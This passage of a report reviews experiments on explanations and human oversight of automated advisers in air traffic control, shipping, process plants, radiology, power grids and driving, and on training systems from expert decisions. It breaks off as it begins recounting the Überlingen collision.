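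In the version where the AI was right only 60% of the time, people who had seen the background information agreed less often with its wrong recommendations. Their agreement fell towards 40% as they engaged more with that information. They reported more mental effort, and their trust in the AI did not change significantly. The conditions suited the method because the AI failed in a particular kind of weather, which the background information showed, and participants had no time limit.

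### When approval becomes a formality

Oversight is nominal when a person has the final say but no realistic chance of using it well. Workload alone can cause this. If checking an advisory properly takes 20 seconds and the system issues four a minute, a controller would need 80 seconds to check each minute's advisories. The controller must skip some checks or let the traffic wait, even if the job description requires checking every advisory.

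Lack of skill can have the same effect, because a controller who no longer knows what a good solution looks like can press the button but has little basis for refusing. Dependence on the system's own data can also have this effect, as when B's position is wrong on every display the controller can see.

Controllers may also have real oversight of only part of a decision. A controller can check whether a turn keeps aircraft A clear of B and C. But if the system has taken into account fuel, delay and the plans of 30 other aircraft, nobody can check in a few seconds whether it has chosen the best turn. Asking controllers to approve a turn as safe is more honest than recording that they approved it as optimal.

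Controllers should approve nearly everything from a system that is nearly always right, so a high approval rate does not show which kind of oversight is taking place. A better test is to put wrong advisories into simulator sessions and count how many the controllers reject in the time they would have at work. (Bainbridge warned against making a live system fail more often to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting it.) If controllers accept most of the wrong advisories, their approval offers little protection, even if the display shows a good explanation and the log records that they opened it.

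The remedy may be fewer advisories, more time or better training. If none of these is possible, keeping the approval step mainly makes the operator responsible for errors they could not have caught. Bainbridge concluded that the response to failures that develop within seconds has to be automatic and reliable. She added that if engineers cannot achieve this, and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process.

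## Evidence from ships, industrial plants, power grids, hospitals and cars

A ship's officer with several minutes to consider a change of course can check it more thoroughly than an air traffic controller with 15 seconds. Operators in other fields also differ from controllers in what they can check advice against and how soon they learn it was wrong. An explanation that helps in one setting may therefore fail in another.

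### Ships

Collision avoidance at sea resembles conflict resolution in the air, but ships move slowly, and their officers can usually see the other ship and call it by radio. Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024), in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, had 34 navigators interpret 16 traffic situations using the displays of an automated collision-avoidance system. The displays had four levels of transparency, which differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data. Van de Merwe's thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, describes the preparation, which included observing and interviewing 11 navigators and holding design workshops with five.

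Greater transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness without adding to their workload. It also helped them understand the system's reasoning equally well in simple and complex traffic. But they took longer to understand its plans when the display included that reasoning. A delay like this may matter little to a ship's officer, but a controller could lose much of the time available for a turn. The experiment measured understanding, so it doesn't show whether the navigators would have refused a bad manoeuvre.

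*Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance* (Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues, 2025) reports less consistent results from nautical students and licensed navigators in a simulator. Participants preferred displays that helped them predict what would happen next. However, the added information did not improve every level of situation awareness, and some participants tended to become passive in their decisions.

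In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026) tried contrastive explanations, which compare the proposed manoeuvre with an alternative. If a controller in the crossing example prefers a 20-degree turn, the explanation might be that a 15-degree turn keeps aircraft A closer to its route.

The ship planner scores each possible route by adding up seven costs, which cover collision risk, the international collision regulations, and changes of speed and course. To explain a choice, a program finds the cost on which the proposed route beats the alternative by the most. It then puts a related measure, such as the closest point of approach, into a fixed sentence. The sentence is faithful in that it comes from the planner's own calculation, but it is one-sided because the program considers only the costs on which the proposal does better. An officer therefore reads an argument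 for the proposal even when the two routes score almost the same overall.

Four experienced officers each watched four simulated encounters and accepted 12 of the planner's 16 proposals. They accepted every proposal that involved only one other ship, but three of the four declined when two ships approached head-on. Those three wanted to talk to the other crews and choose a manoeuvre that would break one of the collision regulations. A better explanation would probably not have changed their minds, because the planner could not negotiate with other ships.

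The officers rated the explanations as useful, but their answers suggested that reading them added to the workload. One officer paid little attention to the explanations in the first encounter because "I could look at the trajectory to understand". Another thought the explanations could shorten reaction times when several ships were involved. Jose and colleagues therefore suggest showing them on request. The study had no group without explanations, and the officers could pause and rewind the video, so it cannot show whether explanations improved their decisions or would help them under time pressure.

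People can also read an explanation before the task starts, so that reading it takes no time away from the task. Pharmer and colleagues told 72 psychology students which factors an aid would use to recommend a turn, including whether the turn followed the collision regulations. The students then had eight seconds to act on each recommendation. They followed the aid more often than students in an earlier experiment, who had followed 71% of the advice from an aid that was right 87% of the time.

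The earlier students had followed 89% of the aid's recommendations to turn right, as the regulations they had learned required, but only 63% of its recommendations to turn left. The explanation may have reassured the later group that the aid followed the rules. But the aid had also changed. The earlier version did not take the regulations into account, so the later group may simply have received advice that looked more conventional.

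### Chemical and nuclear plants

Operators of process plants often have several minutes to deal with a fault, and they can compare an AI's diagnosis with other instruments and written procedures. They can often switch the AI off and carry on by hand. In Chemical Processing's *AI Comes to Advanced Process Control*, Brian Ashcraft, an engineer at the chemical company Dow, says that if nobody can explain what an AI adviser is doing, "the operator is obligated to turn it off". This is one engineer's account, but it gives designers a practical reason to provide explanations.

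Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) tested an AI adviser with 47 participants in a simulated formaldehyde plant (*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*). In one scenario, the automatic pressure control on a methanol tank failed, and the participant had to adjust the flow of nitrogen by hand. All participants had procedures on the screen. One group also had an AI that showed the likely cause of the fault, a short version of the procedure and an exact recommended setting.

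The group with the AI acted sooner, recovered from alarms faster and reported less workload. But both groups were about equally successful at recovering the plant, and the AI group had lower situation awareness. Eye-tracking showed that the AI group looked more at the suggestions than at the full procedure. They also found it hard to follow the AI's recommendations when a reactor fault set off a second critical alarm.

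Some of these results are hard to interpret. The abstract reports an increase in awareness, but the results section reports a decrease. The group without the AI also scored better on overall performance, but the paper describes that measure inconsistently. One passage describes it as how correctly participants stabilised the system, while another says the researchers graded it by recovery time, on which the AI group did better.

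The experiment compared people who had an AI adviser with explanations to people who had no adviser, so it cannot isolate the effect of the explanations. Within the AI group, people who found the suggestions more explainable tended to have better situation awareness, but they may have understood the plant better to begin with. The participants may also have been less experienced than plant operators. *Managing the unexpected* (2025), a study using a similar formaldehyde simulation, recruited mostly chemical engineering master's students, with an average age of 25.

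Faults in nuclear plants can be hard to diagnose. In *Concept of understandable diagnostic cause visualization with explainable AI*, Shin, Kang and colleagues (2025) propose a system that diagnoses them from 391 plant measurements. The system traces each diagnosis back through the neural network to find which measurements contributed to it, then marks the relevant components on a map of the plant. Before the operator sees the map, the system removes contributions that did not support the diagnosis or do not fit a model of how energy and material flow through the plant.

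The filter should make the map easier to read, but it could also hide a fault in the network. Suppose the network diagnoses a pump failure largely from an unrelated temperature reading that happened to change in the training examples. An operator who saw that reading on the map would have good reason to doubt the diagnosis. With the filter, the operator might see only the pump and its neighbours, which would make the explanation more plausible but less faithful.

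The display described by Cho and Lee (2026) in *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* shows more of the uncertainty in a diagnosis. It gives the most likely fault first, and the operator can then open a list of other candidates with confidence levels, the measurements behind the diagnosis and the time left before the reactor shuts down. It also indicates whether a faulty instrument might be causing the symptoms. This check could help with errors like aircraft B's wrong position.

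Cho and Lee's paper covers only the design. The best evidence from licensed nuclear operators is still the series of simulator studies in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*. Information about individual components helped, but separate screens about an automatic agent did not.

### Circuit boards and chest X-rays

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, tested the same kind of explanation on two groups of professionals. In a Siemens factory in Switzerland, 48 workers looked for defects in pictures of circuit boards, with about ten seconds for each. In an online experiment, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in chest X-rays, with about 42 seconds for each.

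Every participant saw an AI score from 0 to 100, where a score below 90 suggested a problem. About half of each group also saw a heatmap that highlighted the suspicious areas. Because most of the images were normal, the researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on normal images and accuracy on images with a defect or lesion.

| Measure | Workers: score only → with heatmap | Radiologists: score only → with heatmap |
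|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% → 96.3% | 79.1% → 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% → 93.0% | 90.4% → 90.4% |
| Correct AI verdicts followed | 93.5% → 98.6% | 72.4% → 82.1% |
| Wrong AI verdicts overruled | 86.4% → 96.9% | 57.7% → 50.8% |
| Time per image | 5.0 → 4.9 seconds | 10.7 → 10.3 seconds |

The heatmap improved both groups' accuracy without slowing them down. The gain in balanced accuracy was about 1.0 standard deviations for the workers and 0.5 for the radiologists, compared with an average of 0.09 across earlier experiments on explained advice. Explanations can therefore help professionals a great deal on some tasks.

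The workers got better at both following good advice and rejecting bad advice. The radiologists did not find more lesions with the heatmap, but they raised fewer false alarms. Based on the figures, they appear to have wrongly reported a lesion in about 23% of healthy X-rays with the heatmap, down from about 32% without it. They also overruled fewer of the AI's mistakes. Most of the change in their decisions therefore seems to reflect a greater willingness to agree with the AI, which helped because the AI was usually right.

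The fall from 57.7% to 50.8% is weak evidence that heatmaps make radiologists worse at catching errors. The AI's accuracy implies that it misjudged only five of the 50 X-rays, so the difference is one extra wrong verdict accepted for every three radiologists. Senoner and colleagues report no significance test for it. The result for the workers also rests on five wrong verdicts, but that difference was statistically significant.

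One likely reason for the contrast is that a circuit board is easier to check than a chest X-ray. If the heatmap highlights a speck of dust, a worker who knows the product can see that no component is missing. If it highlights a faint shadow on a lung, the radiologist knows where to look but may still be unable to tell from the X-ray whether the shadow is a lesion. However, the AI in the circuit-board study was also better, catching 92.9% of the defects, while the AI in the X-ray study caught only 71.4% of the lesions.

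### Clinicians' trust

Senoner and colleagues measured performance, whereas much medical research has measured how explanations affect trust. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, 2024) reviews ten studies with practising clinicians, published up to March 2023. Explanations increased trust in five studies and had no significant effect in three. In the other two, explanations could raise or lower trust, depending on how clear and coherent they were.

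Those totals combine very different kinds of evidence. One study that found an increase surveyed 295 Taiwanese doctors, who were more inclined to trust an AI whose results they considered explainable. In another, 70% of the pathologists who answered agreed that explanations had increased their trust. Neither finding shows that clinicians trusted the AI more when trust was warranted. Rosenbacke rated the risk of bias as at least moderate in all ten studies, and one had only two participants.

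In a study more relevant to safety, explanations made 41 doctors, pharmacists and other practitioners who prescribe chemotherapy more inclined to accept the AI's recommendations but did not help them identify the incorrect ones. An earlier study by the same team found that some clinicians skipped explanations that were long, repetitive or likely to delay a decision, while others used them to confirm what they already believed. Most participants in the ARTIMATION experiment also preferred the display with the least explanation.

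Expertise may affect the results, but not consistently. In another study that Rosenbacke reviewed, marks on X-rays helped emergency and internal medicine doctors make more accurate diagnoses, but the benefit for radiologists was not statistically significant. In the circuit-board task, however, balanced accuracy rose by similar amounts among factory workers (7.7 percentage points) and online volunteers (6.3 points).

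### What time, checking and feedback can explain

The table compares these tasks with air traffic control, power grids and driving. The entries describe typical cases, but some emergencies leave much less time.

| Task | Time to respond | What the operator can check against | When an error shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air traffic advisory | Seconds to minutes | Radar picture, often based on the same data | Within minutes |
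| Ship manoeuvre | Minutes | Radar, the view outside, radio contact | Within minutes |
| Plant fault | Minutes | Other instruments, written procedures | Often within minutes |
| Circuit-board inspection | Seconds | A good example of the same board | When someone tests or uses the board |
| Chest X-ray | Seconds to minutes | The image, earlier scans, a further scan | Sometimes months later |
| Power grid | Often minutes | A separate calculation of power flows | At once, or only after another failure |
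| Driving | Seconds | The view of the road | Usually within seconds |

The best explanation for the difference between the factory workers and the radiologists is how easily they could check the advice. This also fits the earlier maze experiments, in which people rejected more wrong suggestions when the explanation made errors obvious. However, no experiment has shown that ease of checking causes the difference. A direct test would give the same radiologists some X-rays on which a second look shows whether the advice is right and others on which it does not.

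The time available has a less consistent effect. Navigators took longer when a display showed the system's reasoning, but workers and radiologists were no slower with a heatmap. The heatmap marked an image they already had to examine, so it may have saved them some search time. The results from nuclear plants also suggest that explanations work better when they appear with the information operators are already using. Where an explanation appears may therefore matter as much as how much time the operator has.

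Feedback is the hardest of the three to assess, because none of these experiments compared fast and slow feedback. In principle, a plant operator can watch the pressure respond to a new setting, while a radiologist who learns months later that a shadow was harmless will struggle to connect the result with the AI's explanation. Explanations might therefore matter more in radiology, where experience teaches people less about when the AI fails. But slow feedback also lets a misleading explanation go unnoticed for longer.

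### Railways, power grids and cars

According to *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), railway engineers use explanations to debug and validate models, such as those that recognise trackside signals, and to investigate the causes of incidents. These uses don't depend on a quick decision, and an investigator has time to compare an explanation with recordings and other evidence.

Judging these systems may also require railway experience. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) asked participants to evaluate simulated decisions by an AI that looks for people near the track. The researchers expect railway experts would have put even more weight on danger than the participants did.

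A grid operator is in some ways better placed to check an AI's advice than an air traffic controller. An overloaded power line heats up gradually, so the operator often has minutes to act. If an AI recommends opening a switch, the operator can calculate how the power would flow afterwards, which tests the advice without relying on the AI's own reasons. An explanation could help by identifying the line the action is meant to relieve. It should also list the failures the AI considered, because errors are harder to catch when they leave the grid working normally but unable to withstand the next failure.

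Drivers have much less time, since a car travelling at 108 kilometres an hour covers 60 metres during a two-second spoken explanation. If the car announces a lane change several seconds ahead, the driver can look in the mirror and stop it. Emergency braking leaves no time for this, and an explanation given during the manoeuvre may distract the driver from the road. One driving study in the review by van de Merwe and colleagues used a display that showed when automated driving was available, what the car had detected, and what it was doing and why. The driver can check that automated driving is available before handing over control, and can compare what the car has detected with the view through the windscreen. The reason for a sudden manoeuvre can usually wait until it is over, when it may help the driver judge whether to use the system on a similar road.

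## How expert knowledge gets into an automated system

The ship planner in Jose and colleagues' study could not negotiate with other crews, although experienced officers wanted to. Engineers have four main ways to give a system expert knowledge, and each omits some of it.

| Route | What the expert supplies | What happens to it | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | A description of how to do the task | Engineers write it as conditions and actions | Skill the expert cannot put into words |
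| Supervised learning | Recorded decisions | A program finds patterns that link situations to decisions | The reasons, and the options the expert rejected |
| Reinforcement learning from demonstrations | Recorded decisions as a starting point | A program copies them, then improves its score by trial and error | Anything the score does not measure |
| Correction | Judgements of the system's output | Engineers change the system, or it trains on the corrections | Faults that do not show up in the cases reviewed |

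### Rules from interviews and observation

In the early 2000s Eurocontrol, the European organisation that runs the Maastricht centre, was developing a Conflict Resolution Assistant called CORA. Kauppinen and Flynn (2004) expected such tools to matter more once aircraft stopped flying fixed routes, because conflicts would be harder to detect and resolve. As part of the project, Eurocontrol studied the strategies controllers use to resolve conflicts.

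Eurocontrol's *CORA Conflict Resolution Assistant* (2003) describes a trial of three ways for a tool to offer solutions to controllers. The first design calculated solutions only when the controller asked. The second displayed the best solution and carried it out unless the controller rejected it in time. The third ranked solutions in the background, signalled that they were available and showed them on request. Seven of the ten controllers preferred the third design, three preferred the first and none preferred the second. However, their ratings of how well they could work with the system did not differ significantly between designs.

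Engineers can also take rules from published research. *A knowledge‐based conflict resolution tool for en‐route air traffic controllers* describes a program that stores controllers' knowledge as a decision tree. The program answers a series of questions about two conflicting aircraft to reach one or more of eight kinds of solution.

In task analysis, researchers watch people do a job and break it into steps. De Rooij, Tisza and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-Automation Teamwork in Shared En-Route Air Traffic Control*, drew flow charts of how Maastricht controllers detect and resolve conflicts. They based the charts on earlier research and on watching two controllers for two hours each, asking them about their thinking when the traffic allowed.

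According to the chart for detecting conflicts, a controller first compares the heights of two aircraft. If they are at different heights and neither will pass through the other's height, there is no conflict. Otherwise the controller looks at their directions. Aircraft on diverging tracks will not conflict unless one turns, and aircraft on parallel tracks conflict only if they are already less than 5 nautical miles apart. The controller considers relative speed last, because it takes the most effort to judge. A program can follow the same steps. In the crossing example, A and B are at the same height and speed, on converging tracks, and equally far from the crossing point, so the program would report a conflict.

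The charts are less complete where controllers use experience. Controllers remember places in their sector where conflicts often occur, and an interviewer could list these, but the list becomes less useful when airlines start flying direct routes. De Rooij and colleagues also distinguish applying a routine solution from inventing a new one, and a programmer can do little with a step labelled "invent a solution". Controllers report that few situations require a new solution, but those may be the ones in which they most need help.

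### Learning from recorded decisions

In supervised learning, a program receives many situations, each paired with an expert's decision, and adjusts itself until its predictions match those decisions. The experts do not have to explain their decisions.

*A Machine Learning Framework for Predicting ATC Conflict Resolution Strategies* (Guleria, Tran and colleagues, 2021) points out that ordinary air traffic records contain no conflicts to learn from, because controllers have already resolved them. Researchers therefore usually record controllers' decisions in a simulator.

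Van Rooijen, Ellerbroek and colleagues (2020), in *Toward individual-sensitive automation for air traffic control using convolutional neural networks*, tried to predict how a particular person would solve a conflict. Their 12 participants were university staff and students, some of whom had taken a five-day course in air traffic control. Each participant controlled four 20-minute runs of simulated traffic, each with ten planned conflicts. All aircraft flew at the same height.

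Whenever a participant gave an instruction, the simulator saved it with an image of the aircraft's solution space diagram. The researchers rotated each image so that the aircraft always pointed upwards, and cut off the lower half because aircraft rarely turn by more than 90 degrees.

They then trained convolutional neural networks, which are designed for images. Such a network slides small filters across the image to pick out features such as edges and corners, and later layers combine these into larger shapes. The last layer gives a probability for each possible answer. Each participant had three networks:

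- One predicted the type of instruction: a change of heading, a change of speed or a direct route to a waypoint.
- Another predicted its direction, such as left or right.
- The third predicted its size, within broad ranges such as 10 to 45 degrees.

The networks learned from the first three runs, and the researchers tested them on the fourth. Simple accuracy would have been misleading. If a participant changes heading 95% of the time, a network that always predicts a heading change is 95% accurate but never predicts anything else. The researchers therefore used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which for a choice between left and right is

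MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Here TP is the number of right turns predicted correctly and TN the number of left turns predicted correctly. FP counts left turns predicted as right, and FN counts right turns predicted as left. A perfect network scores 1, and guessing scores about 0. With equal numbers of left and right turns, a network that predicted 88% of each correctly would score 0.76.

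The average scores were 0.76 for direction, 0.64 for size and 0.52 for type. The personal networks scored 0.08 higher on average than general networks trained on a mixture of everyone's decisions. One participant's networks averaged 0.72 on that person's own decisions but only 0.37 on other people's, which suggests the participant had an unusual style. Two participants gained nothing from personal networks.

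The general networks were trained on the same number of examples as each personal one, which made the comparison a fair test of whether one person's decisions differ from the group's. But a company could train a general network on all 12 people's decisions, and the extra examples might outweigh the benefit of personalisation. Scarce data is a serious problem in practice. In the MAHALO project, Westin and colleagues found personal networks too unstable to use.

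The image also left out some of what participants knew. Some participants deliberately steered an aircraft towards a distant one for a short time while they dealt with a nearer conflict. The image shows the traffic at one moment, so a network trained on it has no record of such a plan.

### Why an inconsistent expert limits the match

Van Rooijen and colleagues' networks predicted consistent participants better. The correlation between a participant's consistency and the networks' average score was 0.75.

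An expert's inconsistency limits how accurately a model can predict the expert's decisions. Suppose an expert meets the same conflict 100 times, turning aircraft A right 60 times and aircraft B left 40 times. A deterministic model gives the same answer whenever it receives the same input. It would match the expert 60 times by always turning A right, or 40 times by always turning B left, so no amount of training can raise its match above 60%.

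A model that chose at random in the expert's own proportions would do worse, matching the expert in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of cases. The expert would also agree with their own earlier solution only 52% of the time, so replaying an expert's past decisions can match the expert less often than a simple model does.

The 60% limit depends on what data the model receives. Suppose the expert turned B left only when there was a storm to the right of A. A model that received weather data could match all 100 decisions, but one that received only the positions and speeds of the aircraft could still match only 60.

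In Guleria and colleagues' experiment, two controllers resolved 612 and 571 simulated conflicts in Singapore's airspace. The second controller turned the aircraft nearer the crossing point 323 times and the farther one 248 times, so always predicting the nearer aircraft would be right only 57% of the time for that controller. But a model that also used features such as the crossing angle and the number of nearby aircraft predicted both controllers' choices with over 93% accuracy. That figure may be too high, because the listed inputs include the place where the manoeuvre began and the original heading of the aircraft that turned, which are known only once the controller has chosen.

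The limit also depends on how researchers describe a solution. The 14 Swedish participants in *Air Traffic Controller Decision-Making Consistency and Consensus in Conflict Solution Performance* (Westin, Hilburn and Borst, 2015) solved the same disguised crossing four times. Eight of them turned each aircraft twice, so a deterministic model could correctly predict only half the time which aircraft they would turn. But one of these eight always made the same aircraft pass behind the other, so a model that predicted the order of passing could have matched this person every time.

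Inconsistency can be dangerous when a model predicts a number. *Individual Prediction Modelling for Air Traffic Control using Supervised Learning*, a follow-up to van Rooijen and colleagues' work, found that a network could accurately predict exact solutions instead of broad ranges. A common way to train such a network is to minimise the squared error, which pushes its prediction towards the average. In the crossing example, turning A 15 degrees either left or right is safe. If experts turn it left half the time and right the other half, the average is no turn, which would let the aircraft meet.

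### Starting from demonstrations and then practising

A program that copies an expert's decisions is unlikely to become better than the expert. Reinforcement learning can improve on the expert, but a program that starts from scratch may need a huge number of attempts before it does anything useful. Expert demonstrations give it a better starting point.

MAHALO's reinforcement learning is based on Deep Q-Learning from Demonstrations, according to Bonelli, Borst and colleagues in *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control*. In this method, a network scores each possible action. It first trains on an expert's decisions, with a penalty unless the expert's action outscores every other action by a set margin. Suppose the expert turned right, the margin is 1, and the network scores a right turn at 5 and a left turn at 4.5. The penalty is 4.5 + 1 − 5 = 0.5, so training widens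 the gap between the two scores. The network then controls simulated traffic and learns from the rewards it receives, while the expert's examples stay in its training data.

The second phase may improve the expert's solutions, but it can remove good habits that the reward does not cover. For example, a controller may turn an aircraft early because the controller of the next sector expects traffic in a tidy order. If the reward counts only separation and distance flown, nothing in it preserves the early turn once the program finds a shorter route.

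MAHALO does not show how well a system can learn from controllers' solutions. According to Westin and colleagues, the optimised advisories that controllers judged came from a program trained without any of those solutions. They mention another system that learned from controllers' solutions by reinforcement and came close to matching the group's style. Guleria and colleagues describe an earlier attempt to learn from demonstrations. It covered only two-aircraft conflicts at three crossing angles, and the choice of which aircraft to turn was fixed in advance.

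### Testing AI agents like trainee controllers

Recorded decisions rarely cover the situations that a system's own mistakes create. Good controllers resolve most conflicts early, so recordings contain few cases in which two aircraft are one minute from colliding. A system that turns aircraft too late will reach such cases with few examples to copy. Experts can supply the missing examples by watching the system work and correcting it. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) describes a simulator in which controllers can question AI agents, intervene in their runs and replay those runs.

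Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, gave two AI agents a version of an exam for human trainees. New controllers at the British air traffic service NATS take a five-month basic course with about 30 simulator exercises. The researchers recreated these exercises for the agents and hid the final test exercises from them.

Each agent controlled three test exercises of 30 minutes. An instructor watched and wrote a report on four skills:

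- Safety is keeping aircraft apart and making sure they will stay apart.
- Controlling is giving instructions that get aircraft where they need to go.
- Planning is preparing for future traffic.
- Coordination is keeping agreements with neighbouring sectors, such as the height at which an aircraft will leave.

A certified assessor then read the reports and gave an overall grade for each skill. The researchers left out radio communication and human factors, such as resilience after a mistake.

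The agents were the rule-based Hawk and the optimising Falcon. Hawk's developers took its rules from training materials, interviews with experts, and discussions with instructors about Hawk's practice runs.

The table shows whether the assessor found each skill satisfactory.

| Agent and date of test | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | No | No | No | Yes |
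| Hawk, January 2025 | No | No | No | No |
| Hawk, August 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Hawk's developers learned what to fix from the written comments. In January, the assessor thought Hawk's short-term plans didn't always account for the bigger picture. The developers changed it to identify conflicts earlier and move aircraft into position in advance. Some aircraft had also missed their agreed exit heights in January, but every aircraft reached its agreed height in August.

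Both agents failed on safety, although neither let aircraft get too close together, because the grades reflect a stricter standard. Controllers learn to give instructions that keep aircraft apart even if no further instruction follows. If aircraft A needs to climb through aircraft B's height, a controller might first clear A to 1,000 feet below B and wait until they have passed. An agent that lets A climb straight through because it predicts a safe gap may keep them apart in the exercise, but a slow pilot response or a change in the wind could close the gap. The assessor found six cases in which Hawk failed to ensure separation by this standard.

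At least seven instructors graded each of 19 runs, which included runs by human trainees. The average correlation between their rankings was 0.59, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Carvell and colleagues call this strong agreement, but it leaves considerable room for one instructor to reward what another would mark down. The instructors were about as consistent when grading agents as when grading people.

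Hawk's improvement has two other possible explanations. The August test appears to have used the same three exercises, so some changes may have fixed those cases without making Hawk better in general. Over those seven months, the developers might also have improved Hawk even without the comments. Comparing Hawk on new exercises with a version revised without the comments would show how much the comments contributed.

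### What interpretability adds to a correction

Hawk was relatively easy to correct because developers could change the rule that caused a fault. If a neural network planned too late, they might have to collect more examples of early planning and retrain it, without knowing which other decisions would change.

Explanations can also reveal faults that are not apparent from the system's behaviour. Suppose a system advises turning aircraft A right by 15 degrees because of aircraft D, which is 60 miles away on a diverging track. The turn happens to resolve A's conflict with aircraft B, so a reviewer who sees only the turn will approve it. If the display marks D as the reason, the reviewer can object that aircraft on diverging tracks should not affect the advice.

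That objection is also more useful to an engineer than a judgment about one turn. Calling a turn wrong rules out one answer in one situation, and saying "turn right by 15 degrees" gives the correct answer for that same situation. "Ignore aircraft on diverging tracks" corrects every case of that kind, although the engineer still has to allow for aircraft that are about to turn. Procter and colleagues saw controllers identify an overcautious rule in Hawk this way.

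Inputs that people can interpret are useful even when the network itself is opaque. *Human-interpretable Input for Machine Learning in Tactical Air Traffic Control* proposes using the solution space diagram as input, both for models that copy controllers and for models that search for better solutions and explain them. Experts who see the image given to the network can at least say what is missing from it, such as a storm or the controller's plan, but they cannot tell from the image how the network used it.

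The evidence that explanations lead to better corrections is weak. The comments that improved Hawk were about its actions, not its stated reasons. Researchers could test the effect directly by having two groups of instructors correct the same agent, showing its explanations to only one group, and comparing the two revised agents on new traffic. Until then, the argument rests mainly on examples like Hawk's overcautious rule.

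### When experts disagree or are wrong

A system that learns from experts also depends on which experts its designers choose. In the Swedish experiment, trainees tended to turn whichever aircraft they chose to the right. Experienced controllers usually turned the aircraft that would pass behind the other, to the left or right as needed. A network trained on the trainees would probably learn the preference for right turns. Participants also differed in when they acted, and some were much less consistent than others. For six of the 14, the timing varied by 22 to 35 seconds across the four repetitions of a two-minute scenario.

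Asking experts to agree on one answer does not necessarily solve the problem. *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* warns that apparent agreement in group studies may result from groupthink. Designers could instead keep several solutions, record who prefers each and why, and choose one when traffic conditions provide a good reason to.

A system that closely imitates an expert also copies the expert's weaknesses. Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023) warn in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* that imitating one controller may make the whole system perform worse. They recommend judging personalised advice against performance targets as well as the controller's preferences. A model might match a controller's decisions 95% of the time and still give poor advice if that controller habitually resolves conflicts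 too late.

The opposite problem arises when the system's solution is better than the expert's. Carvell and colleagues attribute Falcon's lower marks for controlling partly to its tendency to choose highly efficient routes over the orderly, repeatable techniques that trainees learn. One view is that the instructors were right to mark it down, because other controllers can anticipate a familiar technique and take over from it more easily. The other is that some techniques exist because people have limited memory and attention, and those limits need not apply to a computer.

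Either view may be right, depending on the technique, and simulation can help show which. Engineers could test Falcon's route and the taught solution with late pilot responses, changes in wind and a sudden handover to a controller. If Falcon's route saves fuel and stays safe in all these conditions, there is little reason to reject it for being unfamiliar. If it works only without such disruptions, the instructors have spotted a real weakness. Cocchioni and colleagues add that a solution can be optimal by the measures its designers chose but still unsuitable for the sector.

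### Operators learning from the system

Operators can also learn from the system. A trainee might learn from an explanation how experienced controllers handle a crossing, and an experienced controller might learn a solution that none of their colleagues uses. A system that only imitates experts can help the trainee, but it is unlikely to produce a solution that experts don't already use.

In *Ecological Approach to Train Air Traffic Control Novices*, Borst and colleagues investigated whether the solution space diagram could be used for training. They expected novices to learn more deeply from a display that shows the structure of the problem. They chose novices because they would have no established strategies to unlearn.

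Bainbridge doubted that such a clear display would teach people much. Good performance with the diagram on the screen would not show whether trainees had learned anything, because they might simply be reading off a free heading. In the Swedish experiment, trainees opened the diagram an average of 39.6 times, compared with 33.1 for experienced controllers. This suggests that trainees found it useful, but not that they were learning from it.

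Some students in the ARTIMATION experiment began to doubt their own solutions. They may have been learning from the system's solutions, but the experiment did not test what they could do afterwards without the system.

NATS's basic course would be a good setting for such a test. Trainees could practise with advisories alone, with advisories and explanations, or with neither, and then take the usual hidden exercises unaided. Instructors who did not know how each trainee had practised could grade the exercises. If the group with explanations did better on unfamiliar conflicts, that would be good evidence that they had learned something they could use on their own.

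## How pilots came to accept collision-avoidance automation

A pilot about to hit something has no time to read an explanation, unlike a trainee controller, who can study one after an exercise. Two systems already in service act or issue instructions at that moment without explaining why. On airliners, the Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) tells the pilot to climb or descend. On some American fighters, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control and pulls the aircraft up.

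### How TCAS issues a command

TCAS works independently of air traffic control. FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* explains that the TCAS computer sends radio signals to nearby aircraft and uses the replies to work out where they are and how fast they are approaching. The computer then estimates the closest point of approach and the time left to reach it, called tau. For two aircraft on a collision course, tau is the distance between them divided by their closing speed.

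Above 20,000 feet, TCAS gives a traffic advisory when tau falls below 48 seconds and the aircraft may be too close in height. The crew should look for the other aircraft but not yet manoeuvre. At 35 seconds, TCAS gives a resolution advisory, such as "Climb, climb". In the crossing example, where A and B are closing at 11.3 nautical miles a minute, both crews would hear nothing for more than four minutes, then get the traffic advisory at 9.1 miles apart and the resolution advisory at 6.6 miles.

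If both aircraft have TCAS, the two computers coordinate so that one crew climbs and the other descends. The designers assumed that each pilot would react within five seconds and reach a vertical speed of 1,500 feet a minute. If two aircraft at the same height respond this way, they will be about 1,400 feet apart when their paths cross, but if both descend at the same rate, they will still be at the same height.

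A coloured arc on an instrument shows the pilot which vertical speeds are safe. The traffic display shows the other aircraft's relative height and whether it is climbing or descending. The pilot can therefore see why some action is needed, but not why TCAS chose a climb over a descent.

### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev with 69 people on board and a DHL cargo jet with two pilots were flying at 36,000 feet towards the same point near Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller in Zurich was working alone and moving between two radar screens. Maintenance had disabled the visual conflict alert and the telephones.

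| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
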